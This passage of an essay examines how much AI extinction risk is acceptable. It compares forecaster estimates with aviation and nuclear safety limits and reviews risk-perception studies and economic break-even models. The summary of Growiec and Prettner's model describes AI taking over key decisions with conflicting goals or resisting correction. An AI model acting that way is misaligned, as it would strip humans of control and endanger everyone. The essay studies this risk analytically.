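British safety regulators have used 1 in 10,000 a year as the maximum risk an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public. The superforecasters' figure is just within that limit, while the experts' figure is between five and six times the limit. A government could therefore describe the superforecasters' figure as thousands of times too high or as barely tolerable, depending on the measure it used.

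A risk of 1 in 12,600 is still large compared with the risk of a single flight. A passenger would have to take about 2,400 flights a year, or six or seven a day, to run the same risk. The multiple here is 2,400 rather than 4,200 because the average person takes well under one flight a year. IATA (2025) counted 4.8 billion passengers in 2024, in a world of about 8 billion people, and it counts people once for each flight they take.

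The 1-in-30-million figure is also an average for good years, roughly 150 deaths divided by the number of passengers. In 2025, with 394 deaths and just under 5 billion passengers, the risk was about 1 in 13 million.

### What expected deaths leave out

The expected toll of 632,000 a year is a probability-weighted average, not a count of deaths already happening. The superforecasters' median implies a chance of about 98% that no AI catastrophe happens this century.

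A 1% chance of losing everyone also has the same expected deaths, 80 million, as a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity. But only the smaller catastrophe would leave survivors, more than 7 billion of them, who could rebuild, have children and prevent a repetition. Anyone who cares about future generations or the survival of human culture should consider the 1% chance of extinction worse.

Flying is safe in large part because the industry learns from accidents. IATA reports that the accident rate fell from 3.72 per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025, and it calls final investigation reports a cornerstone of safety. The process is imperfect even in aviation, since investigators had finished only 63% of the 203 inquiries into accidents from 2019 to 2023. After human extinction, nobody would be left to investigate or apply the lessons. Regulators therefore can't bring the risk of extinction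 from AI down to the aviation rate the way aviation did, by allowing accidents and correcting their causes.

The calculation also leaves out permanent loss of control to AI systems, unless it kills people. Someone who considers that outcome almost as bad as extinction would think even the 30,000-fold figure understates the gap based on the experts' forecasts.

### Stuart Russell's calculation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, calculates a larger gap without a survey. In an interview quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he argues that if people accept a 1-in-10-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems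 are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow."

The conclusion requires a yearly risk from AI, which Russell doesn't state. Multiplying his limits by his two ratios (100,000 times 1 in 100 million, or a million times 1 in a billion) gives about 1 in 1,000. A 10% chance of extinction spread over a century gives nearly the same yearly risk. Just before the calculation, Whitworth mentions estimates of 10% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 25% from Dario Amodei, so Russell may have had the lower one in mind. But those estimates have no time frame, and Whitworth describes them as chances of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which is broader than extinction.

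The size of the gap depends heavily on the period each risk covers. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* describes Russell comparing a limit of 1 in 100 million with the roughly 1 in 10 risk that some chief executives acknowledge. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of ten million. If the limit is yearly and the 1 in 10 applies to a century, the correct ratio is about 100,000.

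Koch's version also starts from a tolerated meltdown risk of 1 in a million a year, ten times the figure in Whitworth's interview, but the limit for extinction is still 1 in 100 million. Shortform's *The Man Who Wrote the Book on AI* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview with Russell, gives the same limit. Russell judges that extinction calls for a stricter standard and picks a round number clearly below the nuclear figure. He doesn't derive the limit from that figure by a fixed rule, since the limit stays the same when the figure changes.

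Scaling by deaths would give a far stricter limit. If a meltdown eventually killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill 800,000 times as many, so a limit with the same expected deaths would be 1 in 8 trillion a year. Russell's limit is extremely lenient by this standard, though extremely strict by ordinary ones. The starting figure of 1 in 10 million a year is also open to dispute. Reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima within 32 years, so the world's reactors together can't have achieved that rate. It makes more sense as a design target for a single reactor.

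Russell's looser limit is close to the aviation limit, despite their different starting points. A 1-in-100-million yearly chance of extinction means 80 expected deaths a year, about half of aviation's 150. His gap is larger mainly because he assumes a higher risk from AI. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 5,000 times his limit, and the AI experts' 3% is about 40,000 times. The choice of forecaster again affects the gap more than the choice between nuclear power and aviation.

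### A standard without a number

SARA's respondents said that AI should be at least as safe as aviation, and Noetel supplied the figures of 150 deaths and 1 in 30 million. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems statistically, treats choosing an acceptable failure rate as a separate step that engineers can't take for the public. According to the proposal, no major jurisdiction has yet taken this step. Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard came from expert consensus. Some uses of AI, such as emergency response, have neither an accident record nor an existing agreement to start from, so a public process would have to create the agreement. The proposal concerns failures in particular uses, not extinction, for which agreement would presumably be even harder to reach.

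Most of the gap would disappear if researchers took the public's limit from SARA's trade, in which up to half of respondents would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% is about twice that limit, and the AI experts' estimate of 12% is twelve times it. This comparison is also loose, but the same 933 people's answers can produce a twofold or a 4,000-fold gap.

Dangers other than AI also fail the aviation test. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. If such a catastrophe killed 800 million people, the expected toll would be about 2,800 times aviation's, before adding any chance of extinction. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute reports superforecaster medians of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, which by the original method come to about 13,500 times the aviation toll. The public may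 find these risks intolerable as well. But almost any credible threat to humanity would produce a multiple in the thousands when compared with an industry that kills a few hundred people a year.

A passenger also chooses to fly, knows roughly where the plane is going and can get off at the end. Russell compares advanced AI to a plane that the whole world must board and that never lands. He told the news agency AFP that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). If people expect more safety when they have no choice, the aviation number is too lenient for AI, and the gap is larger than 4,000. SARA's published results don't show how much larger, because the aviation question didn't separate risks people choose from risks others impose on them.

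## Why do the two judgements diverge?

Someone can think an AI catastrophe 5% likely and consider any risk above 0.0001%, or one in a million, unacceptable without contradiction, because the first is a forecast and the second is a judgement about how much risk to accept. The evidence doesn't suggest that the public's limit is so low because people think AI far more dangerous than experts do. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, notes that the public often dreads what experts consider safe, such as nuclear power. For extinction through AI by 2100, however, 912 college graduates gave a probability of 2%, compared with 3% for the XPT's AI experts and 2% for its experts in other fields. The median in Rethink Priorities' poll of American adults was much higher, at 15%. Mandel adds that agreement between the public and experts doesn't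 show that either is right. A limit of one in a million is far below all of these estimates, and people who lowered their estimate from 15% to 3% would have no obvious reason to change their limit.

Researchers have been asking since the 1960s why people accept some risks and refuse others that are no larger. Their explanations include whether people chose the risk, what they get for it, how it might kill them and who is in charge.

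### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr used the risks people already tolerated to estimate how much risk they would accept. He compared the accidental deaths that technologies cause with the benefits they bring, assuming that society finds an acceptable balance between the two by trial and error. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences, because it relies on what people do rather than what they say.

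Starr concluded that people accept roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them, such as electricity generation, when the benefits are similar. He also estimated that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so that people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Since passengers choose to fly and nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe, applying Starr's factor to the aviation standard would turn Noetel's 4,000-fold gap into a 4-million-fold one. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, since Starr studied familiar hazards that kill a few people at a time. His method also depends on society surviving its errors, which it could not do with extinction. And people may put up with a risk without judging it acceptable, because they don't know about it or can't avoid it, as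 with the factory workers who breathed asbestos dust for decades.

Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly instead. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable from each. They saw little systematic relationship between the existing risks and the benefits, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's idea that society has already found the right balance. They also considered most of the current risks too high, but they were willing to accept more risk from things they found more useful.

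The result suggests that low tolerance of risk isn't specific to AI, although 76 members of one organisation can't represent the public. When researchers ask how safe something should be, people tend to say safer than it is now. Some of the 94% support for aviation-grade safety in SARA may reflect this general preference. The link with benefits may help explain why up to half of SARA's respondents accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe when the question included something valuable in return.

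### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) reviewed a decade of studies in which people rated hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether victims could control them. These characteristics fell into two main groups, "dread" and "unknown". Hazards high on dread were seen as uncontrollable, imposed on people, often fatal, capable of killing many at once, and unfair in how they distributed risks and benefits. Hazards high on unknown were seen as new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk.

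Nuclear power is the best-known example. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, whereas a group of professional risk assessors ranked it 20th. Yet experts and laypeople described it in much the same way, as imposed, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year, which was low for nuclear power, while the laypeople also took these other characteristics into account.

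An AI catastrophe would probably score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity. It would kill people who hadn't agreed to the risk, possibly all at once, and even the developers don't fully understand the systems that might cause it. A chatbot that helps with homework would score much lower, because people choose to use it and it soon becomes familiar. SARA's aviation question referred to "AI systems", which covers both, so respondents may have had very different hazards in mind.

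Some of the characteristics that make people dread a hazard are sensible reasons for a stricter limit, although dread can also distort judgement. If a hazard kills everyone, nobody is left to recover. If one group imposes a risk on another, the people exposed can fairly ask who gave permission. Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason because new things are often harmless, but estimates of a new risk are also more likely to be wrong.

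### Comparing 71 AI topics

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, used this kind of rating to compare 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant considered 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, improving health or destroying humanity. They rated how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. The averages were:

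| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Brauner and colleagues then estimated how strongly each person's ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall value they gave AI. With the ratings written as fractions (34.7 becomes 0.347), the results were:

Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

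Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

A ten-point rise in perceived risk goes with a fall in value of 3.6 points among the public but only 2 points among experts. The researchers conclude that experts give risk less weight. This doesn't explain why the public values AI less, though it fits the common idea that people who work on a technology worry less about its dangers. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's own −19.7, because the formula's lower baseline roughly cancels out the smaller weight it gives to risk.

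The two judgements diverge mainly because the public sees less benefit than experts do. If the public kept its own rating of risk and its own formula for combining risk and benefit, but adopted the experts' rating of benefit, its rating of overall value would rise from −20 to about −5, close to the experts' −4. Adopting the experts' rating of risk instead would raise it only to −14. This calculation uses averages and assumes that people could change one opinion without changing the others. Among the public, though, those who saw more risk generally saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among experts (−0.30), who were more inclined to see the same technology as both useful and dangerous.

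The public rated the statement that AI "destroys humanity" as much more likely than the experts did (−20 against −76). The paper's discussion describes the public as more negative about existential threats, but in its results table the experts were more negative about this one, rating its overall value at −81 against the public's −43. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so about 25 would have rated this one, and their average is rough. The public also rated the personal risk from the destruction of humanity at 42, lower than the 67 it gave AI supervision of private life, although the first would kill them. People were presumably combining how bad an event would be with how likely they thought it was, so a rating like this can't be turned into a risk limit.

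The median participant finished the survey in about ten minutes, so the answers are quick reactions. Brauner and colleagues found the experts partly through their own contacts, and 77 of the 119 worked in Germany. The sample therefore differs from the XPT's AI experts, who gave extinction a higher probability than the college graduates did.

### How people judge extinction

People may also set the wrong limit because they find extinction hard to think about. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes an experiment based on a question by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater: between no deaths and 80%, or between 80% and 100%.

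Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans judged the difference between 80% and 100% of humanity dying to be the greater one. If only deaths count, the majority was right, because 80% of humanity is four times as many people as the remaining 20%. The last 20% matters more only to someone who cares about what survivors and their descendants would go on to do. Parfit cared about this, and he thought losing everyone would be far worse than losing nearly everyone.

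The answers changed when the question drew attention to the future:

| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Asked to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Told that survivors would have a long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

*Percentage who saw a greater difference between 80% and 100% dying than between no deaths and 80%.*

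In another version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The British figure rose to 47%, presumably because there were no violent deaths to hold people's attention. The American figure rose only to 29%, which could be due to chance. Many people seem to concentrate on the victims and not think about later generations until someone mentions them. If so, they probably tolerate too much risk of extinction by their own standards, at least compared with the risk they tolerate of disasters that leave survivors. The experiment doesn't show how much of either risk they would accept.

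In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each of which reduced a different risk of extinction. Humanity survives only if it avoids all three disasters, so its overall chance of survival is the three separate chances multiplied together. This makes the most dangerous risks especially worth reducing. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%).

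Participants divided the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when the researchers worked out the relevant ratios for them. Mistakes like these would leave the world in more danger than necessary for the same spending. They don't show that people tolerate too much risk, because the participants were trying to minimize it.

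Neglecting the deadliest threats would also matter less at the probabilities most experts give for AI catastrophe. Raising the chance of surviving AI from 97% to 98% multiplies humanity's overall chance of survival by 1.0103, while raising the chance of surviving some other threat from 99% to 100% multiplies it by 1.0101. The difference is negligible, so a government facing risks of this size should mostly fund whichever project removes the most risk per dollar, and dividing the money evenly would still be a mistake.

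*Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring tolerance. Its 157 participants played 100 rounds of a game. In each round they chose between a safe lottery, with a 50% chance of winning a penny, and a risky one, with a 47.5% chance of winning ten pence and a 5% chance of "extinction". Extinction stopped a player from earning any more and, in one of the game's two versions, also took everything the player had earned so far.

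In the first version, the best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and then gamble. The risky lottery earns 4.25 pence more per round on average, but it has a 5% chance of destroying all future earnings. It is worth playing only when those earnings are less than 85 pence (4.25 ÷ 0.05), which happens with 44 rounds to go. Maier and colleagues found signs of excessive caution in this version, but players also gambled in early rounds, when they had most to lose. By round 50, they chose the risky lottery about 47% of the time. In the version where extinction took everything, players came very close to the best strategy. The experiment doesn't suggest that people are generally reckless or timid about extinction, although players risked losing only a few pounds in a game.

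Earlier research, which Maier and colleagues review, also points in both directions:

| Tendency | Likely effect on tolerance for extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Giving too much weight to small probabilities when someone states them | Too low |
| Giving too much weight to extreme outcomes | Too low |
| Underestimating rare events after long experience without one | Too high |
| Overlooking what people could have gained later | Too high |
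| Considering each choice separately | Too high |
| Caring too little about differences in scale | Too high |

The habit of considering each choice separately may matter especially for AI. Someone might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe from a new model because the model is very useful, then accept the same risk from the next one. After 20 such models, the total risk would be about 18%, which the same person might have rejected as a single decision. SARA's trade involved one risk and one reward, so the answers don't show how people would respond to a series of them.

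These tendencies affect people differently depending on how they encounter the risk. A survey that states a 1% chance of catastrophe may make the risk seem large to people, whereas in daily life with AI they constantly see that no catastrophe happens. They could easily be too cautious when answering the survey and too relaxed the rest of the time.

### Trust, and who gains

Americans consider nuclear power and nuclear waste very risky but worry much less about medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas that can collect in houses. Most radiation experts hold the opposite view, according to Slovic (2012) in *The perception gap*. He attributes such differences partly to trust in the people who manage a technology and partly to whether it benefits people directly. A patient usually trusts the hospital that X-rays her and gets a diagnosis, while someone who lives near a nuclear waste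 site may distrust its owners and get nothing from it.

Distrust can make people's tolerance for risk look lower than it is, and only 23% of SARA's respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Suppose someone would accept a risk of up to 1%, and a company tells her that the risk is 1%. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the company is hiding a risk of 10%, she will put the overall risk at 3.25% (three-quarters of 1% plus a quarter of 10%) and refuse. She might accept the same technology, with her limit unchanged, if an independent inspector she trusted confirmed the company's figure.

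Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who were better educated and knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, but also studies in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more. Teaching people about AI could therefore make them more or less worried, and companies shouldn't assume that public caution comes from ignorance.

The distribution of gains and losses gives people another reason to refuse. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, a large majority of researchers worried that AI's harms and benefits would be shared unequally among the public. Extinction would harm everyone equally, but only some people would profit from taking the risk. If a company with 5,000 employees runs a 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, 50 of them among its own staff. The company's shareholders may reasonably think the gamble worthwhile for themselves,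 while a farmer in Bangladesh who agrees with them about every probability may reasonably refuse it.

Many people may also think they would lose nothing by waiting. In the 2023 survey of the British public that O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. Fewer than 1% of AI researchers said this.

Low expectations could therefore explain some of the support for SARA's ten-year delay, though the British figures may not apply to Australia. The German results, in which the public saw little benefit in AI, are consistent with this explanation. If low expectations are the main reason for the public's caution, tolerance could rise quickly once AI produced a cure for a common disease, even if the risk stayed the same.

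### Do experts tolerate more risk?

AI researchers expect more benefit from AI than the public does, so they might naturally accept more risk to get it. Surveys of their preferences give this some support. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 21% had a positive view of AI, compared with 4% of the public, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. But experts who favour AI do not necessarily think it is safe. The largest group of scientists, 41%, thought that both the risks and the benefits were high, a view held by only 21% of the public.

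Concern is also common among people who work with technology. Mandel cites a 2023 survey of 305 innovators, business leaders, researchers and others by the Pew Research Center and Elon University. In it, 37% were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected by 2035, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Such concern is compatible with most AI researchers' view that the benefits at least balance the risks, since people can think a technology is worthwhile overall and still worry about how it will develop.

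Most researchers don't seem to want progress regardless of the risk. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. Respondents who worked for companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about the risks. This could be because of what they know about the technology or because their salaries depend on it.

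People who work to prevent human extinction appear to be stricter than the public in one respect. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports that a group of them, asked Parfit's question, consistently saw the loss of the last 20% of humanity as worse than the loss of the first 80%. They would therefore have reason to set a lower limit on extinction risk than someone who counts only the immediate deaths. Some of the experts who give the highest probabilities of catastrophe may also be among the people least willing to accept that risk.

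None of these surveys gives a maximum acceptable probability, so they can't show whether experts would accept 1%, 0.1% or less. They do suggest that experts would accept more risk from AI in general than the public would, mainly because experts expect more benefit from it. Whether experts would also accept a higher risk of extinction probably depends on which experts one asks.

### Why company leaders continue to build

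Dario Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10–25% and Elon Musk at 10–30%, and both run companies that develop advanced AI. They may consider such a risk acceptable, but competition could lead them to continue even if they don't.

Suppose five companies are building advanced AI. The head of one of them thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% if all five continue and 2% if all five stop. If she alone stops, she expects the other four to continue with less care, which would raise the risk to 21%. If she wanted only to minimise the risk, she would continue, but she would also sign an agreement that made all five stop. Her decision to continue therefore doesn't show that she finds a 20% risk tolerable.

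Anthropic, Amodei's company, has similarly argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. This argument depends on the risk being higher if the company leaves the race on its own than if it stays, which is hard to check. A company that stays may make its rivals hurry, attract investors to the field and train engineers who later work elsewhere. If its departure would instead lower the risk from 20% to 19%, the same leader should leave. Leaders also have money and status at stake, which gives them a reason to believe that the world is safer with them in the race. All five might believe that they are more careful than average, which can't be true of all of them.

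Many researchers also believe that nobody can stop AI. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. The survey can't show whether belief in inevitability makes people favour speed or enthusiasm makes progress seem inevitable, but it shows that people who take the danger seriously don't always want to slow down.

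Leaders may also think the benefits are worth the risk. A leader who expects AI to cure most diseases and end poverty might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe even if they had no competitors. That leader really would tolerate more risk than the half of SARA's respondents who refused even a 1% risk.

An enforceable agreement to slow down would help distinguish these motives. A leader who continues only because of competitors should welcome an agreement that binds all of them, while one who thinks the benefits justify a 10% risk would have reason to oppose it, because a delay would postpone those benefits. Until leaders face that choice, their decision to keep building is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept.

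## How much extinction risk would a cost-benefit calculation accept?

Economists can work out an acceptable risk without asking anyone to name one. They make assumptions about how much people value consumption and survival, estimate how much advanced AI would add to human welfare, and find the risk at which the expected gain equals the expected loss. Suppose that using AI brings a one-off probability δ that everyone dies, and count welfare after extinction as zero. Using AI is then worthwhile if

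(1 − δ) × (welfare with AI) ≥ welfare without AI

The break-even risk, which is the highest that passes this test, is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

If AI raised total welfare from 100 to 125, the break-even extinction risk would be 20%, but it would be just under 1% if AI raised welfare only to 101. In published work, the acceptable risk ranges from almost zero to anything short of certain extinction, depending on how much AI would add to welfare and whose welfare counts.

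### Growth against survival

Stanford economist Charles Jones set out the problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that he published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The figures here come from the working paper.

In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of use carries a fixed risk of human extinction. To weigh the growth against the risk, Jones uses a typical American estimate that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

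Another year of AI is worthwhile if the growth it brings is at least the extinction risk multiplied by the value of a year of life. In Jones's example, a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption, and a year of AI raises consumption by 10%. If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. At 2% a year the loss is 12%, so people should never start using AI. Jones chose both risks for illustration, but a disagreement this small between forecasters could reverse the decision.

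If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, people should stop using the AI once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

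In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single one, as in the break-even condition above. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The break-even risks are:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
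| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The limit falls steeply between the first row and the second because welfare has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The 7 makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. An average American today has a welfare of 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If consumption wouldn't grow without AI, the break-even risk would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling, which halves what AI can add and lowers the break-even risk to 7.1%. With γ at 3, the ceiling is 6.5, so AI can add even less.

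If γ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

AI's potential to lengthen lives is a better argument for accepting a large extinction risk than its potential to make people richer, because an extra year of life brings a full year of welfare however rich people already are. When AI halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth, the break-even risk for γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%.

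### The value of a year of life

Two other economists apply the same condition and get a far lower limit. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count both human extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom. In their account, doom requires that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁) and takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂). It must then either have goals that conflict with human welfare from the start (*p*₃) or start with good goals that later go wrong and resist correction (*p*₄). This gives:

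p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept. In their baseline case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% one-off risk of immediate extinction. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion support 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would want at least 196 years of AI-driven growth first. If the danger kept increasing as people consumed more, the planner would never use the AI.

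Their limit depends even more on γ than Jones's does, mainly because of the value they implicitly place on life. They set welfare at zero for someone living at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With γ at 2, people already have all but one part in 47,000 of the maximum possible welfare, so even infinite wealth would be worth almost no risk. The last column of this table repeats their calculation with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

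| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, 430 years of consumption is about $17 million, and 47,000 years is almost $2 billion. Nobody values a year of their own life that highly when buying a car or choosing a job. The near-zero limits therefore need a different defence, perhaps that losing humanity is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner mention a possible evolutionary basis for this view, which is that a population can replace members who die separately but cannot recover if all die at once. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people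 would be more cautious about extinction.

Growiec and Prettner's case for spending more on safety doesn't depend on a high γ. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so this sacrifice would in effect set humanity back by only seven years. The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were never to use AI, so a planner can accept a risk and still be willing to give up a great deal to reduce it.

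Some of these limits are above the expert forecasts and others are below them. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, which is below Jones's limit of 4.9% for γ = 2 and above his 1.9% for γ = 3. The superforecasters' 0.38% is above Growiec and Prettner's baseline limit. The comparison is rough because the forecasters weren't told to assume that surviving AI would bring 10% or 30% growth. Even the strictest limit in these tables, about 1 in 87,000, is eight times the 1-in-700,000 chance of extinction by 2100 that the aviation standard would allow.

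### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption and gets a very high limit. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If δ is the risk of extinction, launching it would lengthen people's expected lives when (1 − δ) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

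Bostrom therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others have made. He says launching superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since 170,000 people already die every day.

The 97% limit assumes that medical advances from AI would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If they extended it only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that a year of life in 3000 is worth as much as one next year. A discount rate of 3% a year would lower the 97% limit to about 44%.

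People may also be unwilling to gamble their lives for a higher life expectancy. A 90% chance of dying now and a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of 140 years, yet few people with 40 years left would choose it. Bostrom says few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models account for this reluctance, and he doesn't present 97% as the risk society should accept.

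### Future generations

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, one commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom told a different critic that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that he thought it might be part of a more complicated view and was worth examining separately. Another commenter argued in its defense that most people care mainly about people who already exist, citing falling birth rates, though someone who doesn't want children can still want humanity to continue.

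If AI only makes people richer, the break-even risk in Jones's model falls toward zero as the planner weighs distant generations more equally with the present one. Extinction would eliminate all of those generations' welfare, while extra consumption could raise it only so far. But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too and, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, there would be many more of them. In a simpler example with the same number of births every year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

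Concern for the future therefore doesn't guarantee a strict limit on extinction risk when the choice is between using AI now and never using it. It favours caution much more clearly if future generations could have the same benefits after a delay.

### Comparison with SARA's trade

Under Bostrom's method, the 20 extra years of life in SARA's trade would justify a risk of up to 33%. About half of SARA's respondents refused that trade at a 1% risk. In Jones's second model, 20 extra years without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 8.5%, whether γ is 2 or 3. Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner would refuse a 1% risk, but that planner is offered faster growth, not longer lives.

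Doubt about the benefits could explain some refusals, but only if it were very strong. Someone with 40 years left who cared only about living longer should accept unless they thought the chance of gaining the extra 20 years was below 2%.

Concern for future people is a more plausible explanation. Suppose only people now alive would gain the 20 years, and a respondent values every future year of life equally. The 1% risk would be too high for them if they expected humanity to continue at its present size for more than about 2,000 years. Such a person could agree with Bostrom about what is best for people now alive and still refuse the risk.

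Researchers could raise the offer from 20 years to 200 to identify people who refuse on principle. The larger offer should make people more willing to accept if they are weighing benefits against risks, but not if they object to the gamble itself.

### Whose gamble?

The break-even risk varies widely between people. In Jones's model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only two and a half years of their own consumption. At an extinction risk of 2% a year, that person should want to use the AI for a while, whereas the average American should refuse. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

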